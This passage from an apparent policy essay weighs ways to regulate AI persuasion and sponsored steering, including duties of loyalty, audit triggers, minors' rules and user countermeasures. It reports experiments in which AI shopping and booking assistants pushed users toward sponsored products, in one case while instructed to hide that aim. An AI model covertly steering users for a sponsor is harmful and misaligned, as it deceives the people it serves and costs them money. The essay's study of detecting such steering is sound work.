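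Nobody has tested a fiduciary duty on AI. In finance, Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American states with different rules for brokers and found that a fiduciary duty raised customers' returns on annuities by about a quarter of a percentage point. Loyalty is harder to measure in advice about novels or friendship than in financial advice.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal of this kind in 2019. They doubted that a company could be loyal to users while its shareholders profit from exploiting them. If they are right, a strict duty would force some companies to abandon their business model, a needless expense if the persuasion was harmless. Courts would also take years to work out what loyalty requires, and their rulings would be harder for lawmakers to undo than a labeling rule.

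### Limits on pay for persuasion

Regulators have tried to remove conflicts of interest by changing how advisers earn money. Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice from the end of 2012. A review for the regulator found that sales then fell for products that had paid high commissions. But many advisers left the business, and by 2016 the government was looking for ways to help people with modest savings who could not get affordable advice.

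Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, suggests banning AI companion apps funded by advertising that rewards addictive design. Lange sees a conflict of interest wherever engagement or retention metrics shape an assistant's training. A similar rule for shopping could ban sales commissions for anything an assistant says in conversation, and ban training it to increase sales.

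Such limits would have to work by changing what companies do, because the size of the commission hardly affects what the model recommends. Maier and colleagues told an older OpenAI model how much the booking site would earn. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

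Payment by the sale also has a legitimate use, since a small business pays nothing for ads that fail. Lawmakers could allow it for labeled ad boxes and forbid it only for agents that talk customers through a purchase. Little income depends on those agents yet, so a ban would cost little now and be easy to reverse. Regulators would also learn something if companies had to report what they train their agents to achieve.

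### Limits on how an assistant talks

The idea of limiting length and speed comes mainly from the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at about their length and speed. A rule could set a maximum length and a minimum delay for messages that argue for a sponsor or candidate, but it would not reduce AI's advantage in scale and would also shorten useful explanations.

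A length limit would probably be even less effective on shopping assistants. When Salvi and colleagues told the assistant to hide its aims, it wrote only about 29 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, compared with 67 more when it persuaded openly. It still steered many people. An assistant can neglect a product by saying very little about it, and a length limit would make that brevity look justified.

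The technologist Louis Rosenberg, writing for the think tank CEPA, proposes banning AI from using people's reactions during a conversation to persuade them. The ban targets something a chatbot can do and a poster can't, but a helpful salesperson also responds to a customer's objections. Regulators would have trouble telling the banned persuasion from helpful answers.

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany proposes barring neuroscience and behavioral economics research from AI training data. But a model could learn the book assistant's techniques from any collection of advertisements. Removing the research would also make models less useful to students and doctors, though Skladany would allow some specialized exceptions. Restoring the research later might require expensive retraining, so this is a poor choice for an early rule.

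### Rules for minors

Protecting minors has the most political support. Senator Markey (2026) announced on August 5 that the Senate Commerce Committee had unanimously approved the Youth AI Privacy Act. The bill would ban chatbots from showing ads to minors, let them personalize replies only with recently collected data, and forbid features that encourage more use, such as push alerts (Markey, *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager*). Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another Senate proposal, and IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) describes one targeting features designed to make minors emotionally dependent.

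The advertising ban is the easiest to justify. Research from the 1970s showed that young children often don't recognize a sales pitch, though the evidence is weaker for teenagers. OpenAI already tries not to show ads to under-18s, so a ban would cost it little revenue. Limits on memory are harder to justify because they also make chatbots less helpful, and the evidence on companions is too mixed to show how much harm the limits would prevent.

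All these rules depend on knowing who is a minor. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed European ban on profiling minors for ads applies only when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. Traders need not collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but it lets a company avoid the rule by not checking ages. Requiring proof of age would prevent this but reduce every adult's privacy.

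An age limit of 18 could let researchers compare people just under 18 with people just over it, who are similar apart from the rule. The comparison would fail if many teenagers lied about their age.

### Logs and access

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law for legislators. It would ban the use of chats to choose or customize ads, let users download their own chats, and require companies to publish risk assessments at least quarterly, using measures set by the state attorney general. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which helped create the model bill, says that a federal bill, the People-First Chatbot Act, builds on it.

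The model bill would also bar government bodies from demanding chats without a wiretap warrant, which American courts normally grant only for investigations of serious crimes. This would protect people from surveillance, but it would probably stop a consumer agency from reading conversations to look for steering. Users could still donate their chats to researchers.

A regulator could learn a lot without reading private conversations. It could require shops to keep their assistants' instructions, a list of sponsors, the results of any internal tests of what sells, and total sales of each product. Investigators could then pose as customers and compare how the assistants describe sponsored and other products. That comparison would have exposed the steering in the book experiment.

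Keeping records does not by itself stop AI systems from steering people, but storing a few documents costs little. The main danger is a leak of private conversations, which nobody can undo, so regulators should prefer records that leave those conversations out.

Researchers' legal right to platform data may also be hard to enforce. EU law has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms since October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

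### Tests that bring in stricter rules

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that brings a rule into force. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "if-then commitments", under which a company promises specific safeguards if its AI reaches a specific level of ability. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation is one example, but the company itself judges whether a model has reached it. Lawmakers could instead write a trigger into law while few companies would object. The stricter rule would then take effect without another vote when the condition was met.

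A trigger for shopping assistants might read as follows:

- Measure: Twice a year, an auditor randomly divides 4,000 of a shop's customers between its usual assistant and an identical one that has no information about sponsors or profit margins. The auditor compares the share of each group that chooses a sponsored product.
- Threshold: The usual assistant's share is at least 10 percentage points higher, or 5 points higher for loans, insurance and medicines.
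- Responsible body: The national consumer protection authority appoints the auditor and publishes the result. Shops whose assistants serve fewer than a million customers a year are exempt.
- Consequence: Within 30 days, the shop must remove information about sponsors and margins from the assistant for that kind of product. It can ask for a new test after six months. A shop that refuses the test counts as having crossed the threshold.

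All three persuasive assistants in the book experiment would have crossed this threshold, since they exceeded the neutral assistant by about 34, 29 and 14 percentage points. With 2,000 customers in each group, the margin of error is about 3 points. If about 27% of customers choose sponsored products without steering, an assistant with a true gap of 14 points would cross the threshold in more than 99% of tests, while one with a true gap of 5 points would do so in fewer than 0.1%.

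The 10-point figure is a judgment. The trigger measures steering rather than harm, so lawmakers who object only to harm could limit it to cases where the sponsored products are more expensive or worse. The test would also miss a model trained to favor a brand by name, because removing the sponsor list would not change its behavior. Auditors would need the training records to detect that kind of bias.

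This design would not work well for politics, because ballots are secret and detecting a one-point shift in opinion takes tens of thousands of people. A political trigger would have to be based on what a chatbot writes, such as how often it raises a candidate the user has not mentioned.

Lawmakers can also cancel a trigger when it starts to hurt those it applies to. A 1997 US law set a formula that automatically cut Medicare payments to doctors when spending grew too fast. Congress blocked the cuts 17 times before abolishing the formula in 2015. Doctors were well organized, and AI companies would be too.

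### Sunset clauses and slow rollouts

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has argued for such clauses where technology changes quickly, because lawmakers are likely to get the first version of a rule wrong. A sunset clause makes a mistaken rule easier to remove, but it may also end a useful one.

In the United States, expiry dates have forced lawmakers to make decisions but haven't ensured that those decisions were well informed. When 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. A ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years, when researchers still disagreed about whether it had reduced violence.

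For AI persuasion, an expiry date suits bans better than duties to keep records. If both ended together, lawmakers would have to decide on renewal without the evidence they needed. A review clause, a milder alternative, requires officials to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force.

The idea of capping the pace of rollout comes from economic models such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's, in which a regulator raises the cap as it learns more. Companies already expand in stages. After testing ads in the United States, OpenAI announced pilots in three more countries in March 2026 and in five others in May. It justified the March expansion partly by reporting that trust had held steady and that users dismissed few ads, but neither measure would reveal hidden steering.

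A regulator could use the same stages with better measures. For example, it could let a new kind of sales agent reach 1% of a chatbot's users, chosen at random, and raise the limit if tests showed little steering. Random selection would provide the comparison group that is missing when a product or a ban starts for everyone at once. To avoid penalizing small companies, the regulator could exempt the first 500,000 users. If the agents were harmless, the main cost would be delayed income.

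The evidence that caps would work is still theoretical, and the models behind it are a poor fit for companies that profit from steering. The table compares all ten measures.

| Measure | Evidence that it works | Cost if persuasion is harmless | Can lawmakers undo it? | Does it help them learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Weak | Very low | Easily | A little |
| Keeping sponsors out of answers | Good, from one experiment | Low for AI companies, higher for some shops | Easily | Little, unless trials continue |
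| Duty of loyalty | Indirect, from finance | Possibly high | Slowly | Slowly, through lawsuits |
| Limits on pay | Indirect, from finance | Low now, higher later | Easily now | Some, through reporting |
| Length and speed limits | One experiment, outside shopping | Moderate | Easily | Little |
| Advertising ban for minors | Indirect | Low | Legally yes, politically hard | Some, by comparing ages |
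| Logs and access | Good for detection | Low, with a privacy risk | Easily, except for leaks | A lot |
| Tests with triggers | Untested | Low to moderate | Easily | A lot |
| Sunset clauses | Mixed | Low | Already temporary | Only if records continue |
| Caps on rollout | Theory only | Delay | Easily | A lot, if selection is random |

### What users can do themselves

Users can defend themselves without any new law. In Maier's tests, asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated sponsored flight recommendations, the best result of four short requests. Among the ten openly available models, telling the assistant to ignore instructions about sponsors reduced such recommendations from 47% to 4%, but asking it to act as an independent adviser reduced them only to 20%.

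A table suits flights better than novels, because it can show which flight is cheaper but not which book someone will enjoy. The models also had only two flights to compare, and the researchers supplied both. A real shop's assistant could leave good products out of its table, or the shop could tell it not to make a table at all. Asking a second assistant that the shop does not control would help with both problems.

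Maier and colleagues recommend teaching these techniques in schools, and expect price-comparison sites to keep sellers in check as they did for airfares. But such sites can sell their rankings, as LendEDU did with student loans. Neither remedy is much help to someone in financial distress who is offered a payday loan.

Some people protect themselves by telling the assistant less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. Withholding information makes the assistant less useful to them even when nobody is trying to steer them.

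### The case against early rules

Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission that existing law already covers the harms that the Digital Fairness Act targets, according to Goutbeek. They are largely right about hidden payments. Goutbeek replies that enforcement is too slow, because by November 2025 the Commission had finished only one of the four investigations of TikTok it had opened since 2024.

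The finished case partly supports the companies, though. It concerned a new program that paid users for screen time. TikTok withdrew the program soon after the investigation began, but kept its older addictive features. Existing law can work quickly on a new practice, so regulators might gain more by using it early than by passing another ban, although they would still need records to find out who is paying.

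Rules can also favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. If a test cost $200,000 a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a retailer with $1 billion in sales and 10% from a shop with $2 million. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and Google's relative share grew. Exempting small shops removes much of this disadvantage but leaves their customers less protected.

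Manipulation is also hard to define. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Rules about payments, records and pay avoid the problem because they don't use the word. Rules about a companion chatbot that makes its user feel guilty for leaving, or a campaign's chatbot that openly plays on fear, can't avoid it. EPIC, which supports regulation, told Maryland legislators that one chatbot bill needed amending to reduce the risk that a court would strike it down.

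Some persuasion is useful and people seek it out, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' examples of coaching and weight management. A ban on sponsors' influence would not affect a coach that the user pays, but it would affect a health service that funds an assistant to encourage vaccination. Exempting public bodies would let officials decide whose persuasion is good. Requiring every sponsor to disclose its role would avoid that choice, though some people might then trust the health advice less.

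Advertising also pays for free services. Ji and colleagues model a single AI company that sells subscriptions and ads, and find that in some settings a moderate limit on ads leaves consumers better off than either a ban or no limit. Some people would receive no useful service without ads. This is a good argument against banning all ads, but it does not show that the ads need to influence the answers.

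The hardest objection to answer is that the effects in ordinary use may be too small to matter. When Salvi and colleagues offered people $2 instead of their book in a pilot, almost everyone took the money, so few people can have lost as much as $2 by being steered to the wrong book. If steering changed the choices of 39% of customers and cost each of those customers 50 cents, the average loss across all customers would be about 19 cents. Possible losses are larger for loans and for flights, where the sponsored option in Maier's test cost at least $500 more. But nobody has measured how often real customers follow such advice.

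In politics, covert persuasion barely moved opinions over eight weeks, and the effects of open conversations mostly faded within months. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age*, an older essay on Schneier on Security, calls for new rules on persuasion but also warns against overstating how well the technology works. Supporters of early rules can reply that AI will improve and that a small shift could decide a close election, but they cannot yet point to an election that AI persuasion has changed.
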